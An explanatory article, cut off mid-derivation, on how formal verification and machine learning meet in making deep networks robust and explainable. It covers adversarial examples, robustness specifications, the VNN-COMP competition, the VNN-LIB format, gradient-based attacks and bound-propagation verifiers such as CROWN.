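# Robust and explainable deep learning: what formal methods and machine learning can offer each other

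## Two faults of deep networks and two research fields

Robust and explainable deep learning is the study of two faults in deep neural networks, the programs behind most modern image recognition, speech recognition and automatic game playing. A tiny change to an input can make a network give a wrong answer, and it is hard to find out why a network gives the answers it does. Formal methods is an older branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove that a program or circuit does what it should. For about a decade, researchers have tried to combine the two fields, using proof to make networks dependable and machine learning to reduce the work of proving.

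### What a trained network is

A deep network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel in each colour, and the output is a score for each category, such as "sloth" or "race car". The category with the highest score is the answer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum z. The most common such function is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer with ReLU therefore computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer of weighted sums.

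Training sets the weights automatically, starting from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction reduces the error on a collection of labelled examples. Pushmeet Kohli, who led research on robust machine learning at Google's laboratory DeepMind, described those examples as a partial specification in the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). The examples fix the right answer for only some inputs.

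Developers then measure the trained network's performance on a test set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. The score is an average over inputs that resemble the sample, and it provides very little information about the worst input. If each pixel in a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels can change by up to two brightness levels either way, that one image has up to 5^784 variants, roughly 10^548. A test set of ten thousand images could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

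### Adversarial examples

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) illustrated the gap in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* with a photograph of a three-toed sloth. A classifier labelled it correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a carefully calculated pattern of noise was added, the classifier labelled the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. The noise changed no pixel by more than 0.0078, which is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The two pictures look the same to a person.

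The altered sloth is an adversarial example, an input slightly and deliberately changed so that the network gives a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) traces the first empirical observation of such examples to work by Szegedy and co-authors in 2013. A robustness claim covers a set of changed versions of an input, called the perturbation set, which is often every input within some distance ε of the original.

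Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose one unit takes all of them as input, with weights of size 0.01. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.0078, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the unit's sum by 0.0078 × 0.01 × 150,528, or nearly 12. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by about 0.03, because the shifts mostly cancel. Many invisible changes can therefore add up to a large one when they all push the sum the same way. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that the field has struggled to understand why these vulnerabilities exist, and they count robustness to small bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

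Recent measurements support them. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares ordinary networks with networks trained to resist attack, using the photograph collection ImageNet and allowing attacks to change each pixel by up to 4/255, twice the limit in the sloth example. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, the resistant networks kept between 26% and 64% accuracy. On unaltered photographs they scored between 50% and 84%, compared with 93.58% for the reference network, so resistance also reduces ordinary accuracy. The figures under attack may overstate the networks' resistance, since a stronger attack can only lower them. Kohli and colleagues reported that many models that had looked robust against weak attacks fell to essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

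The worst case matters even without an attacker. The same DeepMind researchers described software agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as humans on average, yet failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. Random sampling almost never found those mazes. In the interview, Kohli drew on a lesson from ordinary software, where developers shouldn't count on a defect staying hidden, because either an adversary or natural conditions will expose it.

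### A mechanism nobody can read

A deep network is hard to interpret even for someone who has its weights and can recompute every step of a decision, because the arithmetic doesn't amount to a reason. Jeannette Wing's review article *Trustworthy AI* makes a rough comparison between a deep network and a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. For ReLU networks the comparison is nearly literal. Each ReLU is a branch that passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has up to 2^1000 combinations of branches, and within any one combination it computes a plain weighted sum. A programmer who finds a bug in hand-written code can usually point to the line, but no weight in a network is labelled with a concept such as "sloth".

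By Wing's test, a system is explainable if its outcome comes with a justification that a human can understand. The usual attempts at such a justification are attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to a decision. Most of them come with no guarantee that the scores are right.

Each fault makes the other worse. Kohli pointed out that an examiner can judge a person from a few answers because the examiner is also human and knows roughly how people think. Nobody has that knowledge about a network that recognises a school bus but calls it an ostrich after a slight change to the picture. Understanding the network's mechanism would let engineers predict where it would fail, and a bound on its worst behaviour would reduce their need to understand it.

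These faults are a nuisance in a film recommender but can be dangerous on the road or in medicine. Wing cites graffiti that stopped a classifier from recognising a stop sign, and noise that made a classifier label a benign skin lesion as malignant. Aviation shows most clearly what standards a learned component must meet. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) lists collision avoidance and camera-based taxiing, take-off and landing among the functions that learned software might perform. But aircraft software must satisfy the international standard DO-178C, and verifying that it does already takes more than half of the development cost. Since the 2010s the standard has accepted mathematical proof, which is a different and stronger kind of evidence than an accuracy score on a test set. Astrée, a tool used in industry, checks C programs of up to a few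 million lines for the absence of run-time errors, with very few false alarms.

### Model, specification, proof, counterexample

Formal methods go back to the program logic of Floyd, Hoare and Naur in the late 1960s, and four ideas explain much of how they work. A model is a mathematical description of the thing under study. A trained network's layers and weights already provide one. A specification is a mathematical statement of what the system must do for every input in a stated set. A specification for the sloth photograph could require "sloth" to get the highest score for every image that differs from the photograph by at most 0.0078 in each pixel. A proof shows that the statement holds for the whole set, and a counterexample is a single input for which it fails. Wing writes the goal as M ⊨ P, "model M satisfies property P", or as E, M ⊨ P when the claim also depends on assumptions about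 an environment E, such as traffic.

A finite argument can cover 10^548 images, or even infinitely many. Kohli compared this to reasoning about a room, which contains infinitely many points but is enclosed by six planes (four walls, floor and ceiling), so one can reason about the planes instead. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification or to find an input that violates it. It can do something similar layer by layer, using guaranteed limits on each value in place of the planes.

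A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. For example, suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals the absolute value of x. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1, which is true. A quick verifier that looks at the two terms separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1, so it can conclude only that the sum is at most 2. It is sound, because the bound of 2 is correct, but incomplete, because it cannot prove the specification. A slower verifier that treats x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases finds a bound of 1 in both and proves the specification.

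Falsification is the search for an input that violates the specification. Trying a million values of x in the toy network would find no violation, but it would not prove that the network meets the specification. If the limit were 0.9, the same search would almost immediately find a violating input such as x = 0.95, and one such input is enough to prove that the network fails the specification.

Urban and Miné recall Rice's theorem, which implies that no automatic procedure can decide for every program whether it is correct. Toolmakers therefore give up some automation, generality or completeness, and try to keep soundness. ReLU networks are easier in this respect because they have a finite number of branch combinations. A verifier can in principle check them all, but the number is so large that this is difficult in practice.

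The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, scores tools on these properties. Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing when it runs out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the input, and the organisers run the network on it. The burden falls on that tool because a counterexample is easy to check this way, while a claim of proof is not. Even after six rounds of the competition, Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

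### The DeepMind agenda of 2019

On 20 May 2019 Kohli gave a talk at the London School of Economics called *Towards robust and explainable artificial intelligence* (2019). According to the abstract, both faults, adversarial examples and the difficulty of interpretation, seriously hinder the use of deep learning in safety-critical work, and the talk would discuss how the formal methods and machine learning communities could collaborate. The Federated Logic Conference (FLOC, 2018) had listed a talk with the same title and abstract in its programme for a summit in Oxford the previous July.

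The post with the sloth, which Kohli and three DeepMind colleagues published on 28 March 2019, gives a clearer idea of what the collaboration might involve. They adopted the programmer's definition of a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, and set the machine learning community three tasks.

The DeepMind group's first approach was to test networks by searching for the worst case instead of sampling at random. For agents that learn by trial and error, the group had built one search that directly minimises the agent's expected reward and another that learns from experience which situations are most likely to cause failure. These searches found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to uncover. The second approach was to train networks to reduce the worst violation. If a program can compute a limit on that violation quickly enough, and the limit varies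 smoothly with the weights, training can reduce the limit along with the ordinary error. The group reported strong results from a very simple kind of limit on two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, contrary to what researchers had expected.

The group treated the remaining task, proof, as an optimisation problem. For an altered image x′, let v(x′) be the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the right class, so that the network errs where v is positive. Finding the maximum of v over the whole perturbation set is usually too hard, but finding an upper bound U on it is much easier. If U is negative, no altered image in the set can fool the network. A positive U is inconclusive, because the true maximum may still be negative. The group therefore described its method as sound but incomplete.

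They closed with four directions for the field. Machine learning should help with testing and proving, since hand-made methods would not keep up as systems grew. Engineers needed publicly available tools, with some standardisation. Specifications had to cover properties that matter in the real world, not only small changes to images. Because correct behaviour is hard to write down, systems should also learn specifications from partial human statements and feedback.

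Kohli thought the last of these was the crux. "You can only verify what you can specify", he told Wiblin, and he saw proving as a hard search problem of a kind people had solved before. He was optimistic because good tools can now show whether many important programs halt, even though no program can decide this in general, and because the building blocks of a network are simpler and more uniform than those of ordinary software. But the models are also large, with hundreds of millions of parameters in some cases, according to the post.

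Although explanation features prominently in the talk's title, none of the three tasks or four directions concerns it. The abstract appeared again in April 2020 under a shorter title, *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

### Five challenges from the formal methods side

Researchers in formal methods had drawn up their own list. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in July 2016, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) found that learning makes it hard to supply each of the three inputs a verifier needs: the system, its environment and the property. They named five challenges and a principle to meet each one.

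| Challenge | What makes it hard | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list all the variables of rush-hour traffic, let alone every behaviour | Identify the assumptions under which the system is safe, monitor them at run time, and gather data actively |
| Formal specification | It is unclear what a specification for recognising humans would even be | Specify the whole system, for example that the car keeps a minimum distance |
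| Modelling systems that learn | Networks have huge numbers of parameters and may change as new data arrive | Replace learned parts by simpler abstractions, and obtain explanations from them |
| Computational engines | Most tools answer yes or no, where robots and cars call for probabilities and degrees | Develop randomised and quantitative formal methods |
| Correct-by-construction design | No theory covers the assembly of learned and ordinary components | Build specifications into the learning, and combine checks at design time with checks at run time |

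The two lists overlap less than one might expect. The DeepMind group started with the network and looked for properties of its inputs and outputs, while Seshia and colleagues started with the car. A classifier that satisfies a robustness specification around every test photograph does not guarantee that the car brakes in time, and a car can keep its distance despite an occasional misclassification. The first item on Seshia and colleagues' list, modelling the environment, is missing from the DeepMind post. The formal methods list includes explanation, but chiefly as an aid to verification, because a component that gives reasons for its predictions is easier to model.

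### What each field hoped to get, and how far they talked

Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces* (2018) records the questions for discussion at a March 2018 seminar that Kohli helped organise and Seshia attended. (Model checking proves or disproves a property by rigorously exploring a system's possible states.) Machine learning was to get safety guarantees, counterexamples to train on, and perhaps explanations from formal methods. In return, learned programs might help verification handle larger systems, choose the abstractions that make a proof feasible, and turn unreadable error traces into something an engineer could follow. The Oxford summit that summer also covered both directions, with talks on proving the robustness of networks and on using deep learning to guide automated theorem provers.

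Six years later, Caterina Urban, who co-wrote the 2021 review, still saw too little conversation between the fields. In the abstract of her October 2024 keynote, *Abstract Domains for Machine Learning Verification*, she wrote that much verification research had proceeded with "minimal dialogue and collaboration with the ML community", which often underappreciates it. She placed some of the responsibility on formal methods researchers and proposed to survey ways of making formal methods more appealing to machine learning researchers.

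This is one well-placed researcher's judgement, no count of joint papers or shared tools supports it, and the evidence from VNN-COMP is mixed. The 2025 competition took place at a symposium on AI verification alongside CAV, a leading conference in formal methods, Urban's field. But its winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors with the machine learning library PyTorch and tightens its limits by gradient ascent, which works like the training of networks but maximizes a quantity instead of minimizing it. NeuralSAT, in second place, adapts the clause learning of logical solvers, and PyRAT, in third, comes from the same tradition of program analysis as Astrée. The fields have thus borrowed a good deal from each other's algorithms, though this doesn't show whether many people who train networks for a living take any notice. Calls for the two communities to meet have also continued. The abstract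 of a February 2026 talk, *Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2026), still attributes many of the difficulties in assessing networks to the absence of explicit specifications and formal guarantees.

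## Writing down what a network must do

Developers train networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program. For example, no engineer can write a rule that takes the brightness of a few hundred thousand pixels and returns "contains a pedestrian" exactly when the picture contains one. Such a rule would make the network unnecessary. But verifying a network requires equally precise conditions on its inputs and outputs. Researchers have mostly proved weaker statements that they can write down, so the value of a proof depends on how close the weaker statement is to the original requirement.

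### Local robustness and its gaps

The most common of these statements is local robustness. For a reference input x and a distance ε, it reads:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change to any single input number. The formula requires the network to give nearby inputs the same answer it gives x, written class(x), so nobody has to define a pedestrian. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) give a version for networks that output a quantity, in which the output may change by at most a small δ. They point out that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the formula covers inputs that appear in no data set.

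The robustness formula doesn't require the label to be correct. A network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, and does so for every picture within ε, is still robust at that picture. Goodfellow and Papernot also object, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, that the formula covers only the neighbourhoods somebody has listed, and nobody can list every natural input in advance. They add that the shape of the neighbourhood is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep ε small because people agree that everything that close to x deserves the same label, but the true region of pedestrian pictures is presumably much larger and less regular.

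Demanding robustness at every point doesn't help either. Suppose each pixel can take any value between 0 and 1 and the formula holds at every x. Any picture can then be changed into any other in steps no larger than ε, and since the class cannot change at any step, the network must assign every picture to the same class. A useful classifier has boundaries between classes, and it cannot be robust right next to them. Developers want robustness on the inputs that the network will receive in use, a set known as the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise definition of that set. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

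### Engines, cameras, handwriting and sentences

Several benchmarks in the 2025 verification competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, test properties closer to what a user would ask for. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from recent sensor readings. Some of their specifications require ordinary robustness when 2 to 16 of at least 400 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Others require monotonicity, meaning that as readings shift by 5% to 20% from a recorded point, the estimate may move only in the expected direction. If rising vibration is a sign of wear, for example, more vibration must not lengthen the predicted life. The Collins set also contains if-then rules, which require the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. ACAS Xu, an older benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, uses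 rules of this form too.

An if-then rule is the closest thing here to an ordinary specification, because an engineer can defend it without looking at any training examples. But it requires inputs that are meaningful individually, such as a temperature or a speed, unlike pixels, which mean almost nothing on their own.

The MetaRoom benchmark therefore defines its specification by camera movement. Its networks sort indoor objects into 20 categories, and the camera may slide along one axis or turn about another. MetaRoom projects a dense three-dimensional map of a room into images across that range of movement and takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The resulting box covers every view in the range, but it also contains pixel combinations that no camera position produces, because real pixels change together when a camera moves. A proof over the box therefore holds for every real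 view in the range, while a counterexample may be an image that no camera could take. The benchmark's example movements are tiny, at 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees, and a camera on a moving robot would exceed both almost immediately.

Some changes to an image are too large to specify usefully with a box of allowed pixel values. Slanting a handwritten digit, for example, alters many pixels completely, though people still read the same digit. For the distribution-shift benchmark, the team behind the verifier Marabou used a generative model, a network that produces images. It takes a digit and a short list of numbers describing a slant, and outputs the slanted digit. The team joined this model to a digit classifier to form a single network. The specification requires the classifier to be right for every list within a small ball in the space of these lists. This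 covers a change people would recognise, but only in the forms the generative model can produce.

The safeNLP benchmark applies a similar idea to text. One of its two data sets covers users asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other covers medical questions. The benchmark includes altered versions of each sentence, meant to preserve its meaning, which were made by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase whole sentences. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned every version into a vector, a list of numbers, which the benchmark limits to 30 entries. The specification requires a small classifier to assign the right class to every point in the smallest box that contains all the vectors for one sentence. A new paraphrase may still fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

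### Requirements that compare two runs

In all of these cases the verifier can consider one run of the network at a time. Even for the Collins monotonicity rule, it only compares the output with a number already known from a recorded point. NN4Sys, another benchmark in the competition, includes networks that predict how many records a database query will match. For these networks, the larger of any two inputs must produce the larger output. Neither input is fixed, so the verifier has the harder task of reasoning about two runs together. Researchers call such properties relational.

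Global robustness is the standard example. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it over a region of inputs. For any two inputs y and ŷ in the region that differ by at most ε, one chosen output may differ by at most δ. A network can meet this condition and still be useful, because its output can change gradually across the region. Their example is adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic should never produce drastically different control actions.

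A verifier can limit the difference between two runs' outputs more tightly by tracking that difference directly than by studying each run separately. Suppose a network returns its input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the two runs' inputs differ by at most ε = 0.01. Studying each run separately shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier can't rule out a difference of 1. Tracking the difference gives the true limit of 0.01. Fukuda and colleagues therefore compute limits on the difference at each unit of the network, as well as on the unit's value in each run.

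Fairness can take the same form. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish individual fairness from group fairness. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar outputs. It is global robustness with a different measure of distance, and a single pair of similar people with very different outputs refutes it. Which people count as similar is a moral and legal question. Group fairness requires the people who receive a given classification to have the same demographics as the population. Because it concerns proportions, no single pair of people can refute it, and a verifier needs a description of the population. Dolcetti and colleagues add that the two notions can seem to conflict.

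### The VNN-LIB format

Most verifiers read their specifications in a common format called VNN-LIB. The specification file accompanies a separate file with the network itself in ONNX, an exchange format for trained models. A VNN-LIB file describes a violation, so its author has to turn the requirement round. Take the earlier toy network for the absolute value of x, whose output must never exceed 1. In version 2.0 of the format, the core of the file could look like this:

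```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The last line negates the requirement. If the verifier shows that no input satisfies all three assertions, it has proved the requirement. Any input that satisfies them is a counterexample.

Version 1.0, which made the format a standard, allowed only one network with one input array and one output array. It was also verbose. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines for a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes.

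When VNN-LIB could not express a specification, benchmark proposers changed the network. LinearizeNN, a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues include, compares a controller for taxiing aircraft with a simpler linear approximation. The comparison involves inputs and outputs in the same inequality, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. The networks in the ml4acopf benchmark predict settings for an electrical grid. Checking those settings against the physics of alternating current requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not support, so the proposers built the whole check into the network as extra layers. These changes work, but they put part of the specification inside the network being tested, where a mistake is easy to overlook.

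In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint that users who merged several networks into one file to get round version 1.0's limits were no longer verifying the files they deployed. They also list more basic faults. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and tools ended up with incompatible variants. Users could not specify whether a verifier should use exact real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. The format also lacked a formal semantics, which would define the exact mathematical problem each file represents, so nobody could prove that a tool treated its files correctly.

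Version 2.0, released on 14 December 2025, has a formal grammar and semantics (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). A file can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and constrain values in hidden layers. Two declarations marked "equal-to" refer to the same network, so an author can state global robustness directly and a verifier can reuse its results from one copy for the other. The mark "isomorphic-to" links networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

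The word "real" in the example above is another addition. An author who uses it explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and accepts that the result may be wrong for the deployed program, which rounds its arithmetic. Many existing tools reason this way. Roy and colleagues could have declared them non-compliant, but thought that equally undesirable.

The new version of VNN-LIB in principle removes the need for LinearizeNN's extra connection, because an assertion can include both inputs and outputs. But its arithmetic operations are the same as before, so the sines and cosines of ml4acopf still have to go into the network. Changes to VNN-LIB also cannot fix ONNX, which has no formal semantics of its own. The ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator, the basic step of most image networks, in one sentence with no proper mathematical definition.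 A working group has been developing a precise subset of ONNX since 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

It is too early to tell how quickly tools will switch to the new version. VNN-COMP covered both versions in a tutorial in January 2026, and Daggitt planned to send a team of students to help developers upgrade. The July 2026 competition again used ONNX and VNN-LIB as its standard formats (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

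### Verification as a programming-language problem

Even in version 2.0, a specification describes arrays of numbers, while the people who need one think in terms of speeds, switches and sentences. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap, and it is a large part of their argument that verification has become a problem of programming-language design.

They describe a program that contains a network f. One function, e, turns real objects into vectors for the network, and another, u, turns the network's output into something the program can use. Proving the whole program safe requires three results. First, the network must satisfy some property of vectors. Second, any network with that property, once wrapped in e and u, must satisfy a property of real objects. Third, any component with that property of real objects must make the whole program safe. Verifiers prove only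 the first. Engineers often leave the other two to informal reasoning, where mistakes are easy to make.

Suppose a car must brake at any speed above 100 km/h under certain conditions, and e divides the speed by 200 before passing it to the network. The specification then covers inputs above 0.5. If a programmer later changes the divisor to 250 but forgets to update the specification file, the verifier will still check inputs above 0.5, which now correspond to speeds above 125 km/h. The proof may succeed even though the verifier has not checked speeds between 100 and 125 km/h.

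Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input x that can only be "Yes" or "No", encoded as 0.0 and 1.0. The exact constraint is that x equals one of these two values, but each such constraint drastically increases the computation needed for verification, and twenty of them give more than a million combinations. The common shortcut is to let x take any value from 0 to 1. A proof over this range is still valid for the two real answers, but the verifier may report a violation at 0.97, which is neither answer.

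They want one high-level language from which a compiler can generate both the verifier's files and the training objective. Two prototypes, CAISAR and Vehicle, already let an author write a property once and apply it to every image in a data set. Vehicle also lets the author define e and u, and it can export a verified property to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, as one step in a proof about the whole system. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues used it to verify the safety of a simple autonomous car controlled by a network, in a world with chance events and imperfect information. But Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR does, and no existing tool has all five features on the wish list of Cordeiro and colleagues. (Daggitt is an author of the wish list, of Vehicle and of VNN-LIB 2.0, so this isn't an outsider's assessment.)

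The argument is persuasive for controllers whose inputs are measured quantities, since a compiler could prevent the scaling bug above. It is weaker for perception, because with a camera, e includes the street, the weather and the lens, and nobody can write that function in any language. A better language would at least make it obvious that the definition is missing.

### Learning the specification

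One response is to learn the missing part from data, as Kohli and colleagues hoped in 2019. Some benchmarks already do this to a degree. A trained model produces the slanted digits, and paraphrases from a language model help set the edges of the safeNLP boxes. In LinearizeNN, a generative model turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variation in the surroundings, into the picture the controller receives. A proof then covers the pictures this model can produce. If the model has never learned to draw a wet taxiway, the proof does not cover wet taxiways, and the verifier's output does not show the omission.

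The circularity is most obvious in cGAN, a benchmark on image generation. A network generates a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the specification requires the vehicle in the image to be about that far away. The benchmark measures this distance with a second network, which was trained together with the first. A successful proof therefore establishes that the two networks agree, and it succeeds even if both have learned the same mistake.

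Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that machine learning could propose candidate invariants and properties, which formal tools would then check. This is safer for invariants, the intermediate facts used in a proof, than for requirements, because a wrong invariant fails the check. A formal tool can prove that a network has a property, but not that the property is desirable, and a rule inferred from the network's own behaviour may well include its bugs. Biased data make this worse. A lending rule learned from prejudiced past decisions would reproduce the prejudice, and a formal tool could then prove that the network follows the rule. Catching these errors requires information from outside the data, most obviously from people who review proposed rules and reject the bad ones.

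### Trying to break a specification

Of the things one can do with a specification, searching for a violation takes the least computation. For local robustness, the standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let v again be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that the attack succeeds where v is positive. PGD starts at a random point in the perturbation set and calculates, for each input number, whether raising it would raise or lower v. It moves every number a small step in the direction that raises v, moves any number that has left the set back to the edge, and repeats. If it gets stuck, it starts again from another point. The older fast gradient sign method takes only one such step. For one competition benchmark, the team behind α,β-CROWN ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starts and discarded the images on which the attack succeeded.

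Failure to find a violation can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is poor. Take a network with ten inputs between 0 and 1 for which

v = −1 + max(0, 200 × (m − 0.99)),

where m is the smallest of the ten inputs. Violations exist: when all ten inputs equal 1, v is 1. But v is completely flat unless every input exceeds 0.99, and on flat ground the gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. A random start lands in the useful corner with probability 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. A thousand restarts would make no practical difference, and a tester might well report that the network had withstood a thorough attack.

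The danger is real, though networks in practice are rarely this contrived. The competition's SoundnessBench consists of networks with violations planted where PGD struggles to find them. The ml4acopf proposers adjusted the permitted changes and the tolerated errors until simple PGD no longer found violations easily. This makes the benchmark challenging, but its limits reflect the strength of one attack as well as the needs of a power grid.

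Agents that learn by trial and error are harder to test because chance affects whether they fail. If an agent fails once in a million episodes, random testing needs about a million episodes, on average, to find one failure. The two DeepMind searches mentioned earlier were built to find failures sooner. The one that drives down the agent's expected reward needs no gradients. The one that learns to predict failures doesn't need its predictions to be guaranteed correct, because the tester still runs the agent on the situations it picks out, and a bad prediction only wastes a run. Kohli and colleagues also found that the agent still failed nearly every time on some mazes after they removed many of the walls, so the complexity of those mazes was evidently not the cause.

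A search that finds no violation still doesn't prove that none exists. SobolBox, a 2025 competition entry, samples inputs evenly, refines the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this answer as high-confidence but unsound. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 5 for the tool with the next-highest count. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than a millionth, SobolBox's count rose to 437. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that finding n failing inputs shows only that at least n exist, whereas an engineer responsible for security wants an upper bound on the number.

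## How a verifier proves a property of a network

To determine whether a counterexample exists when an attack has failed to find one, a verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set of inputs. Where the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the problem into cases.

A network with two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

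f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The network puts an input in the positive class if f exceeds 0.5. At the point (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1, so f is 2. Suppose each coordinate can move by up to 0.6, so that x1 lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and x2 between −0.6 and 0.6. The verifier has to prove that every point in this square stays positive and that f never exceeds 3.25 on the square. Both claims are true, but the second is harder to prove. Below, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 are the inputs to the two ReLUs.

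### Why the general problem is hard

Given a VNN-LIB file, a verifier has to decide whether any input violates the requirement. This is hard because each ReLU can be on (z is at least zero) or off, and a network has many possible on/off patterns. For any one pattern, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs, and finding the worst input is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem with fast algorithms.

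Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For problems in this family, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof translates logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. Each puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, then s = a + b + (1 − c) counts the parts that hold, and ReLU(1 − s) is 0 if the condition is met and 1 if it fails. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Any input that makes all of these quantities zero solves the puzzle. A verifier that was complete and fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle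 fast, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. The 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included 100 random puzzles encoded in this way, with up to 100 variables. Three tools answered all of them within the time limit. PyRAT found a solution for each of the 50 solvable puzzles but proved that there was no solution for only 9 of the 50 unsolvable ones.

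### Interval bounds

The form of bound propagation that takes the least computation keeps one lower and one upper limit for each number in the network. In the example, z1 is smallest when x1 = 0.4 and x2 = −0.6, and largest when x1 = 1.6 and x2 = 0.6, so it lies between −0.2 and 2.2. The same limits hold for z2. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and 2.2, so f lies between 0 and 4.4. These limits on f are correct, but they don't prove either claim.

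Intervals are loose because they treat the two sums as unrelated. z1 reaches 2.2 only if x2 is 0.6, and z2 reaches 2.2 only if x2 is −0.6, so no input can make both sums reach 2.2. In a deep network, each layer adds more of this error to that from earlier layers.

### Linear bounds

A better method remembers how each value depends on the input. Suppose the verifier already knows that a ReLU's sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU always passes z on. If u is at most zero, it always outputs zero. Researchers call such a ReLU stable, and it causes no trouble. When l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier encloses its bent graph between two straight lines:

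αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1

Both ReLUs in the example are unstable. With α = 1 for each, f is at least z1 + z2, which equals 2·x1 because x2 cancels. Since x1 is at least 0.4, f is at least 0.8. That proves the first claim, and 0.8 happens to be the exact minimum.

CROWN, published in 2018, applies this idea to deep networks by working backwards from the output. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. For a lower bound it replaces each ReLU by its lower line where the weight is positive and by its upper line where the weight is negative. It then substitutes the sums of the layer before and repeats until only the inputs remain. The result has the form w·x + b, and its minimum over a box with centre x0 and radius ε is

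w·x0 + b − ε(|w1| + |w2| + …)

For the example, this gives 2 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 again. The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first apply the same procedure to every hidden layer, starting with the earliest.

CROWN chooses the slope by a fixed rule: 1 if u is larger than −l, and 0 otherwise. Its successor α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent. In the example, slopes α1 and α2 give the lower bound

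0.4(α1 + α2) − 0.6|α1 − α2|

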